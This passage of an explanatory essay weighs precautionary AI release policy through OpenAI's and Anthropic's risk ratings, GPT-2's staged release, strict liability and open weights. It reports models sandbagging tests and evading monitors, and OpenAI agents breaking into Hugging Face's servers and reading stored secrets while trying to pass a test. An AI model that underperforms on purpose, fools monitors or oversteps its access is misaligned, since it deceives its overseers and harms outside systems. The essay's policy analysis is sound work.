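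OpenAI gave the clearest statement of the rule in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI studied past attacks that had done severe harm and found that they all required skill in discovering exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently, so it chose a test for each skill. It regarded passing all three as necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests were easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks had no defenders trying to interrupt the attack. OpenAI therefore ruled out a High rating for a model that failed any test, and presumed that a model that passed all three was High.

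GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On the test of consistency, in which the model attacks flawed web applications, it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%. OpenAI had cleared the predecessor because it was not consistent enough, but with 34 tasks and three attempts at each, the gap is only about three successes. If the cut-off was somewhere in that gap, luck could have decided which model OpenAI presumed dangerous. In its own tests, the security company Irregular found GPT-5.3-Codex slightly worse than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws. The model solved none of Irregular's challenges that required planning a realistic attack in several stages.

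The consequences for users were mild. Anyone who logged in could use the model's cyber abilities, though people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to an older, less capable model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" in cybersecurity. He seemed to present the rating as a finding, although the company's position was that it could not be sure the model had reached that level.

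On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before from preliminary results. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and continued testing.

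OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company had found by 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit writing, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did well and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI rated the model Critical. Two days later, the company released it with new safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and reserved its most advanced cyber functions for selected testers and defenders.

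The developer had settled the question by release for only one of the four models, Astra. The presumption of danger was correct in that case, but one case is little evidence of how often the rule is right.

### What the mistakes cost

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous, and that the tests fail to clear all of those and 30% of the harmless ones. The percentages are invented. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

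| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 0 | 665 | 665 |
| Not cleared, so restricted | 50 | 285 | 335 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 50 of the 335 restricted models, or about 15%, are dangerous. The other 285 restrictions are needless, which is 5.7 for every danger caught. If *L* is the cost of missing a dangerous model and *R* is the cost of a needless restriction, the rule pays only if

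50 × *L* > 285 × *R*, or *L* > 5.7 × *R*.

An uncleared model has a 15% chance of being dangerous, which is above Ruth's threshold of one in twenty and below Daniel's of one in two. Her threshold makes sense if missing a danger is 19 times as bad as a needless restriction, and his makes sense if the two are equally bad. For an uncleared model, they disagree about whether missing a danger is more than 5.7 times as bad as a needless restriction.

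For the harms in these policies, the ratio could easily be that high. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a dangerous model without extra safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. Then *L* is $2 billion, and the rule is worthwhile as long as a needless restriction costs less than about $350 million. A filter on questions about biological weapons probably costs much less than that, while keeping a flagship model off the market for half a year might cost much more. The same test results can therefore justify the filter but not withholding the model, which fits the developers' practice of responding to a presumption of danger with safeguards.

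The calculation overstates the case for Ruth's rule in at least two ways. First, it assumes that restrictions always work. If they prevent only half of the harm, the required ratio doubles to 11.4. Half may be too pessimistic, since Astra on its own refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, and the company adds other layers of protection. Second, the calculation compares the rule with no restrictions at all, whereas Daniel would restrict any model that the tests showed to be dangerous. If they showed this for 20 of the 50 dangerous models, Ruth's rule would restrict only 30 more dangerous models than Daniel's, with the same 285 needless restrictions, and the required ratio would be 9.5.

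The most doubtful assumption is that a dangerous model never passes the tests. Models sometimes do worse on a test than they could, which researchers call sandbagging. The testing organisation Apollo Research saw GPT-5.3-Codex do this on some questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected in experiments that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. A presumption of danger protects people when a test is inconclusive, but not when the test wrongly indicates that a model is safe.

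### Tests that no longer tell models apart

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. If passing a test leads to a presumption of danger and every new model passes, the presumption becomes permanent. Biology shows signs of this. By July 2025, every model that OpenAI compared on a set of virology problems, including the much older GPT-4o, scored above the average human expert. OpenAI soon announced the same presumption for GPT-5 in almost the same words. By February 2026, it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models".

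In the example above, saturation raises the number of harmless models that the tests fail to clear from 285 to all 950. Only 5% of the restricted models are then dangerous, the same share everyone expected before testing, so the tests no longer contribute to the decision. The rule is then worthwhile only if *L* is more than 19 times *R*.

This also weakens the argument that bearing the burden of proof gives a company a reason to test its product. A developer that already has the safeguards and can reuse them for each release gains little from an expensive study to show that its model is safe. It will probably accept the presumption of danger instead.

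The presumption lasts partly because each model is usually more capable than the last. If Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, it has no reason to expect that it could do so for a stronger successor, and a presumption that lasts for that reason is working as intended. But if the first presumption was a mistake, every later one may repeat it.

Developers can also write harder tests, as OpenAI did for Astra, and their tests still clear some models. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than Opus 4, did not come near the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI ruled out a High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex in AI self-improvement, its category for models that speed up AI research. This reply is convincing for cybersecurity, where a computer can check in seconds whether an exploit works, and where OpenAI settled the question about Astra in 25 days. It is weaker for biology, where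 the best evidence would come from watching novices work in a real laboratory with and without the model, which is slow, costly and sometimes too dangerous to attempt. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 but gave no date for a verdict. With a deadline, a company would at least have to say whether it still had a reason to presume danger.

### Rules that a company can rewrite

A developer that writes its own safety rule can also change it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy it had applied to Opus 4 with version 3.0, a full rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with such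 a policy can still presume that its models are dangerous, but without that lead it is no longer committed to pausing, the most demanding consequence of the presumption.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that it stays more protective than the competitor. This is reasonable up to a point, because restricting one model achieves less when people can get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold, even though it wants to release the model.

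The same framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When Astra came close to Critical, the company paused the work that broke its new security controls and later continued smaller-scale work under them. Whether this counts as a halt depends on whether those controls amounted to the missing Critical standard. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the 2025 version, saying that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical models and that the document "isn't much of a commitment". Another post, *ChatGPT Agent*, added that outsiders had basically no way to disprove a claim by OpenAI that it had met its own security standard.

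Presumptions also make it harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Commenting on a repost of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published when Opus 4 came out, one reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The reader also asked whether this distinction meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment. If a duty begins only when a company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, the company can delay the duty by presuming that the model has crossed it and never making a formal finding. Its policy could prevent this by attaching the same duties to a presumption as to a finding.

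These are strong objections to relying on a company's promise, but they don't refute the rule itself. A published policy has some value, since journalists could report Anthropic's change only because the old pledge was public. The rules are also becoming less voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union.

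Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) went further in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, written a few weeks after the release of Opus 4. They argued that companies should not be the only judges of what is safe enough, just as food and drug manufacturers are not. They wanted governments, academics and civil society groups to help set thresholds for intolerable risk, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. They also said that a developer's plan for a model approaching such a threshold must include refusing to release it. Their proposal addresses a gap in the cases above, in which Anthropic and OpenAI found their safeguards sufficient every time.

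A margin of safety, however, means setting the threshold below the level of ability that would be intolerable, so tests will fail to clear more harmless models. If the margin raised the share of uncleared harmless models from 30% to 50%, the required ratio of *L* to *R* would rise from 5.7 to 9.5. That could be justified for pathogens, but it would be harder to defend for toxic language, which the same researchers include among the eight kinds of risk for which they recommend thresholds.

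### Making developers pay instead

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The incident led Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, to ask who should pay when a model does damage. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* proposes that American courts or state legislatures treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous, or "abnormally dangerous", activity, like blasting with dynamite.

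The proposal works quite differently from the precautionary stance, although the two sound similar. In most American accident cases, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. A blasting company, for example, must pay if an explosion damages a neighbour's roof, but it does not have to prove beforehand that the explosion will be safe.

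Courts often decide which activities qualify by using six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. For a frontier model they point in both directions:

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Models have broken into outside systems during tests | The risk from any single use is tiny |
| The harm is likely to be great | Developers' own thresholds describe catastrophes | The data taken in the July breaches was fairly harmless |
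| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | No known safeguard stops every jailbreak | A developer can vet users or withhold the model |
| The activity is uncommon | Few companies build frontier models | Huge numbers of people use them |
| The place is unsuitable | A dangerous test may run on computers connected to the internet | A hosted model is equally dangerous wherever its servers are |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Few users need the most dangerous abilities | The same abilities help defenders, and the model has many other uses |

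Porcaro relies mainly on the third factor, which developers have also done the most to concede. Anthropic wrote of its own safeguards that no classifier is perfect. The fourth factor depends on how a court describes the activity. A court could treat building and testing frontier models as uncommon, just as few people set off dynamite although many drive through the tunnels it helps create. If the court looked at ordinary use of the models instead, the factor would favour the developer.

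Porcaro admits that the case is uncertain, largely because courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for activities that threaten injury or property damage. A hospital patient's death after a cyberattack would fit that tradition, but the theft of a customer's data might not.

If a court did accept the argument, developers would have to pay for harm but could still release whatever they liked. The dangerous model from earlier has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, so a developer that expects to pay for all of it faces an expected bill of $2 billion. It therefore has a reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the amount it takes off that bill. No outsider has to decide beforehand whether the tests were good enough. The developer also could not avoid paying by showing that it had rated the model High and followed its own policy.

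That makes strict liability attractive to someone like Daniel, who wants to keep tools available without letting companies ignore the damage, but it works badly for the largest harms. A company that could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt would expect to pay only $500 million for the same risk, so it would spend too little on protection. Money also cannot compensate people killed by a pathogen, which is why Ruth would want a presumption of danger as well.

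Downloadable models pose a further problem. Porcaro suggests that a court might hold the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly responsible, so that the victim could recover full damages from either. A developer that only published the model's weights would be neither the host nor the user, so it might owe nothing, even though it could never take back the release.

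## The staged release of GPT-2 and the norms that followed

In 2019, AI researchers usually published a new model in full, weights included, so that others could check the work and build on it. On 14 February, however, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and released only a much smaller version.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, so a user could type an opening and it would continue the text. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a story about a biologist from the University of La Paz who had found them. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics, though it sometimes described fires burning under water.

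OpenAI worried that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

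In May OpenAI adopted a schedule it called staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions of GPT-2, and between releases it would study the models and watch how people used the most recent one. Meanwhile it shared the two largest versions with selected partners.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Sample texts and a list of possible misuses |
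| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less risk of misuse than with the full model; many others could already train one this good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Readers found the text almost as credible as real news; detection was unreliable |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Slightly more credible text; no strong evidence of misuse |

### What OpenAI learned between the steps

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group of readers, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of GPT-2's better samples for the test, as a propagandist would. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

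Three months later OpenAI released the full model, partly because of another Cornell survey. Readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI said that the small rise of 0.19 from the 774-million version made it more inclined to release. But small rises can add up, as OpenAI itself argued six years later about ChatGPT agent, and the total rise from the 355-million version was 0.84.

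Detection was the second line of research. OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was not good enough to use by itself. For example, if one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written and a detector misclassifies 5% of posts of either kind, then out of a million posts it flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones, but also 49,500 written by people. About five in six of the flagged posts are therefore false positives. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. At 99.9%, only about one flagged post in eleven would be a false positive.

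OpenAI also looked for misuse. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it, and conceded that it could not know about every threat.

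The lack of apparent misuse before November 2019 was limited evidence of how people would use the full model, because the public had only the smaller versions. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. If so, spammers who ignored a rambling version might still adopt a coherent one.

### The objections of 2019

The Verge reported three main complaints in the days after the announcement. Critics said that OpenAI was stopping other researchers from reproducing its work, that it had exaggerated the danger, and that it had helped frighten the press.

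Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, thought that OpenAI had put most academics at a serious disadvantage because they could not afford the computing power to rebuild GPT-2. Other critics argued that open publication matters most when research might be harmful, because outsiders can then look for faults and devise countermeasures. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company was acutely aware of the trade-off and was considering inviting more people to test the model.

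Anandkumar also argued that withholding the model would not stop the people OpenAI feared most, because a government that ran propaganda campaigns could easily pay for computing power that a university could not. If she was right, the restriction mainly affected people who would have used the model well.

Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, thought that a lack of good prose rarely held propagandists back, since they mostly copied and pasted from other stories. He added that spam filters check the sender's internet address and recent activity as well as the writing. In terms of marginal risk, the argument is that GPT-2 would add little harm because propagandists could already get text easily. This is convincing for a crude hoax that thousands of people share, but less so for messages tailored to each recipient, because someone would otherwise have to write each one.

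Much of the dispute was about the burden of proof. Rao also said, "I don't think [OpenAI] spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous." His objection assumes openness by default, which OpenAI had not accepted. Brundage answered that the company wanted to err on the side of caution because publishing the full model would be irreversible. He also said OpenAI had been warning about a broader class of future systems and should have distinguished them more clearly from GPT-2.

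That lack of clarity added to the complaint about the press. According to one headline, OpenAI had built an AI so powerful that it "must be kept locked up for the good of humanity". OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before most researchers could see it, and Rao thought the company had primed them with its own story. Brundage said OpenAI had told journalists about the model's failures and hoped they would notice more themselves.

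The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model because that side had received little careful attention. It did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

### Practising before it mattered

OpenAI also had a reason for withholding GPT-2 that applied even if the model was not dangerous. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that the company had withheld the model partly because it might be misused and partly as a symbol. Cameron expected progress to speed up, and thought that if researchers did not change their publishing habits while the change still seemed like "a big joke", they would not be ready to do it in five years, when it would be very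 important.

In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles as one of the exciting uses of a similar model. Cameron and his colleagues also wanted to frame the subject before another company released such a model in the usual way.

This argument answers Rao quite well, since a drill can be useful even when there is no danger. But people in a drill usually know that it is one, whereas many readers took OpenAI's announcement as an alarm about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI did use the word "experiment", but it also gave "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for withholding the model. Shevlane found that the field's way of awarding credit made this worse. Calling a model new and dangerous also claims credit for its novelty, so researchers thought OpenAI was boasting about what they considered an ordinary improvement.

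Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, tested both of OpenAI's arguments in June 2019, when he announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing power that Google had given him free. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and explained how propagandists might use the model. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told him that the model itself would probably do little harm, and that it mattered more whether AI researchers learned to respect a colleague's decision to wait. Leahy changed his mind at once and did not release the weights. His copy later turned out to be much worse than the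 original.

Other people were not persuaded to hold back similar models, or were never asked to. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI noted that nobody had yet published a copy of the full model, two graduate students at Brown University released one of roughly the same quality. They had used about $500,000 worth of free computing power, but most of it went on experiments that proved unnecessary, and one of them thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model whose output was easier to steer. Cameron admitted that the spread of such models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the full GPT-2 in November.

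Several companies did cooperate. Hugging Face held back its own large copy, and the Israeli company AI21 did the same out of respect for OpenAI, though it said it thought the risk of fake news was overstated. Nvidia withheld the weights of a much larger model but published the code for training it. Shevlane attributes some of this restraint to companies' internal reviews and fear of bad publicity, which universities mostly lack. He judges the staged release a partial success that delayed a malicious actor's access to a comparable downloadable model by about four to seven months.

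Commercial interests worked against the delay. Google's cloud team supplied computing power to Leahy, the Brown students and Salesforce, apparently because researchers who built such models on Google's chips would find it easier to keep using those chips. After the publicity around Leahy, the team asked the Brown students to release their copy quietly.

OpenAI's restrictions also prompted some of the copying. The Brown students built their own version of GPT-2 because they wanted to study the model and could not get access. Rowan Zellers, the lead researcher of a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, said that OpenAI's partnership programme offered only a demonstration of a smaller version, so the team trained Grover, a model designed to write fake news. Readers found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people, but the team could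 also adapt the model to detect its own articles. Zellers concluded that withholding models from researchers was the greater danger.

This is good evidence that outsiders can find defences, and weaker evidence that publication makes people safer overall. Websites would have to run the detector on everything their users posted, and readers would have to care about the result. Zellers accepted both points. A developer could also have given his team proper access without publishing the weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it after an unflattering report. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2 and had four by August.

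Many of the researchers Shevlane interviewed rejected the idea that they should control what happened to their work. Some regarded a trained model as knowledge, and knowledge as good for society. Shevlane replies that a model is also a machine, and that researchers often barely understand how it works inside. Others thought that governments should deal with misuse, because scientists have no power over the people who commit it. The Salesforce researchers supported this view by estimating that training GPT-2 cost about $250,000, while fine-tuning a comparable model for a new task cost about $3, so thousands of users made the important decisions after release.

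A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures, arguing that if training is very expensive and adaptation costs almost nothing, a developer that publishes the weights gives up its only chance to influence how people use them. This second inference seems better. A developer cannot foresee every use of a model that is cheap to fine-tune, which is a reason to keep some control over it unless someone else is about to publish an equivalent.

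### From staged release to hosted models

That last condition was less of a problem for OpenAI's next model. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, so students with free credits could not easily copy it. In June OpenAI announced that customers would use GPT-3 through an API, while the weights stayed on its own servers.

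GPT-3 wrote more convincing fake news than GPT-2, the misuse OpenAI had worried about, and readers generally could not tell it from real articles. OpenAI opened the model to customers anyway because it could now vet the companies that built products on it, scan the text going in and out, and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It no longer had to choose between publishing a whole model and withholding it. Researchers could also study GPT-3 without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, which addressed much of Anandkumar's complaint, although they could not examine or alter the weights.

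The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product. OpenAI had both safety and financial reasons to keep the weights private, so the decision is weak evidence of how much money it would have given up for caution.

Hosting a model and giving users access to it became much more common than releasing progressively larger versions. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how developers came to test a model, add safeguards and then release it, instead of holding it back. The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that staged release was not very useful for something so easy to copy, but might set a precedent. Staging also takes longer than most companies are willing to wait. Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later wrote that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

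In February 2023, Meta tried an approach between hosting a model and publishing it, offering the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them. A leak had also preempted the developer's release plan for Stable Diffusion the year before. In July, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially. The leak may have made that decision easier, but Meta also had business reasons to want developers to build on its models.

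In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its advice on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and be ready to act if the risks grew. The agency looked at marginal risk, meaning the harm that open weights add to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. Its position was almost exactly openness by default, with a plan to look for evidence that would overturn it. Rao had made the same demand for proof in 2019 but had not included a plan to look for it.

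In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first downloadable language models since GPT-2. Before publishing them, it fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High threshold. The Middlebury researchers had done something similar with extremist texts in 2019, but OpenAI now had a fixed level of ability to compare the result with. After this result, it published the weights straight away, rather than releasing a smaller version first as it had with GPT-2, because a capable model can't be recalled once its weights are public, whether the release takes one step or four.

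### Reading the absence of misuse

In 2019, OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. The model may have been harmless, or it may have been dangerous and the staged release may have prevented misuse. A rough calculation shows that the nine months of staged release provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

Suppose someone in February 2019 saw a 20% chance that the full GPT-2 was dangerous. Suppose also that a staged release of a dangerous model had a 70% chance of reaching November without anyone noticing serious misuse. In 100 such cases, the model is harmless in 80 and dangerous in 20. No serious misuse is noticed in the 80 harmless cases and 14 of the dangerous ones, so if none has been noticed by November, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 20% to 14 out of 94, or about 15%. The 70% is invented, but it should not be low, because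 most people did not have the full model and investigators had no reliable way to recognise its text.

The period after November 2019 is more informative, since by then anyone could download the full model. If a dangerous GPT-2 had only a 20% chance of causing no visible harm through several years of free use, and no harm was seen, the estimate falls to 4 out of 84, or about 5%. This evidence is still limited, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, and better text generators appeared so quickly that a propagandist who ignored GPT-2 may have preferred a newer one.

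Cameron's argument did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so none of this settles whether the practice run was worthwhile. The evidence on that question is what researchers did later, and it is mixed. Cameron had expected new publishing norms to be very important within about five years. Five years later, the US government saw too little evidence to restrict open weights. Two years after that, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, citing thousands of software flaws the model had found.

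## The argument for restricting by default

The case for the precautionary stance rests on five premises:

1. Some misuse of powerful AI models would be severe.
2. Developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them.
3. Delaying a release gives defenders time to prepare.
4. Developers who decide separately will release too much.
5. Withholding a model from the public lowers the risk.

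Together they give Ruth a reason to wait when tests are inconclusive. They do not show that waiting does more good than harm, because that also depends on what people lose by going without the model.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, defend the first two premises in detail, but their conclusion is narrower than Ruth's. They argue that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish as open weights, at least at first, and they recommend structured access to keep many of the benefits. Daniel could accept all of that and still want to open every hosted model to every customer.

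### Severe misuse

Seger and colleagues are mainly worried about "extreme" risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. A model might help untrained people obtain a biological weapon, or help attackers damage critical infrastructure. In 2023 they conceded that models were arguably not yet capable enough to enable the most extreme harms, so their premise was partly a forecast.

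Earlier forecasts of this kind have a poor record. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, points out in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that people called open weights extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, but the fear passed both times.

That record is a good reason to distrust the people who raised the alarms, but a weaker reason to think the next model is harmless, because it can do more. Lambert doesn't base his argument on the record. He considers the danger to computer systems far more tangible than the hypothetical fears about GPT-4, and accepts that cyberattacks might be a point at which publishing weights becomes morally grey.

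The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was stronger evidence of the danger than a simulated attack, which may be easier than breaking into a real company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. The agents were looking for a way to pass a test and obtained only limited private data, but a person who wanted to do damage could have given similar agents a worse goal.

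The premise is therefore well supported for cyberattacks. The incident provides no evidence about biological weapons, for which developers still rely mostly on tests that stand in for laboratory work.

### What a developer can take back

Open release has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it. Users may never install a corrected version of a flawed model, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason to keep the old one. Fine-tuning can also add abilities the developer never tested, so a model that was safe at release may be unsafe a month later.

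For thirty years, programmers have published the source code of ordinary software, and strangers have found and repaired many of its faults. Seger and colleagues accept that this openness has helped defenders more than attackers, but they doubt that it will do the same for highly capable models, because researchers need much more time and money to find a model's flaws and often have no straightforward way to fix them.

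This reply is convincing when the flaw is in the model itself, but less so when the model is used to find flaws in other software, because maintainers can use the same model to find and fix those flaws. Publishing the weights then helps both attackers and defenders, and the premise is only that the developer can't later undo the release.

That still matters because it lets Ruth answer Daniel. She would withhold a model with a one-in-five chance of doing more harm than good, and he asked why the bad outcome should get extra weight. She can reply that it doesn't need extra weight to justify waiting. Suppose publishing the model's weights is worth +100 if the model is safe and −300 if it is dangerous. Waiting six months loses 10 points of benefit, but by then the board will know whether the model is safe.

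| | Safe (80%) | Dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Wait six months, then publish only if safe | +90 | 0 | +72 |
| Host the model now, and switch it off if dangerous | +95 | −30 | +70 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, but waiting has a much higher one because the board can still publish later and cannot undo publication. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*, and it depends on the board learning something while it waits. If the board knows no more after six months than it does today, publishing then is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = +12, which is 8 points less than publishing now.

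Hosting the model is almost as good as waiting in this example, and may be the best way to learn. The numbers are invented, but they show why the second premise supports restricting weights much more strongly than it supports restricting a hosted service.

The figure of −30 assumes that the developer notices the harm early. That is plausible for thousands of small frauds, since the developer can stop the rest after discovering the first few hundred, but much less plausible if a single customer needs only a week of help with a pathogen. If all 300 points of harm occur before anyone notices, switching the model off prevents none of it, and hosting is worth 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 300 = +16.

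Two other risks of a hosted model are hard to reverse. A customer who has obtained a working exploit keeps it after the company closes the account. Thieves may also copy the weights, which would make the model downloadable without the developer's consent. Anthropic is setting up new computing systems to protect its weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Theft is a realistic concern because in the July incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, as Axios reported. An outsider with a comparable model might also be able to break into a developer's systems.

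### How much time a delay buys

A delay helps defenders only if they can use the model in the meantime. If a developer keeps a model that finds software flaws entirely to itself, maintainers don't learn about the flaws it finds, and those flaws remain when someone else releases an equivalent model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing tries to avoid this by giving selected organisations access to the model while withholding it from the public.

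Estimates differ on how long they have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Lambert's range is six to 18 months, but he counts from when a closed laboratory first has the ability, which may be well before the public hears of it. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

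The value of those months depends on how fast people repair things. Suppose the model finds 1,000 flaws, and maintainers and users repair half of the remaining ones every 90 days. After *t* days they have repaired a share of

1 − 0.5^(*t*/90),

which comes to 60% after four months and 80% after seven. The table also shows what happens if repairs take twice as long, or if one flaw in five sits in equipment that nobody will ever update.

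| Delay | Half repaired every 90 days | Half repaired every 180 days | Half every 90 days, but a fifth never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 37% | 48% |
| 7 months | 80% | 55% | 64% |
| 12 months | 94% | 75% | 75% |
| 18 months | 98% | 88% | 79% |

These percentages overstate the benefit of a short delay, because an attacker needs only one open flaw. Suppose a hospital's systems contain five of the flaws, any of which would be enough. At the fastest repair rate in the table, the chance that at least one is still open is 92% after four months, 67% after seven and 28% after a year. Most such hospitals would therefore still be exposed after a four-month delay, even though most of the flaws would have been fixed. Defenders can do better by starting with the worst flaws in the most important systems, but only if someone tells them which those are.

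Critics of withholding say that substitutes will arrive anyway. OpenAI makes the same prediction in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which says that many outside models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" to the models that broke into Hugging Face. If a substitute arrives after four months, the developer has given up four months of benefits and revenue, and the attackers still get their tool.

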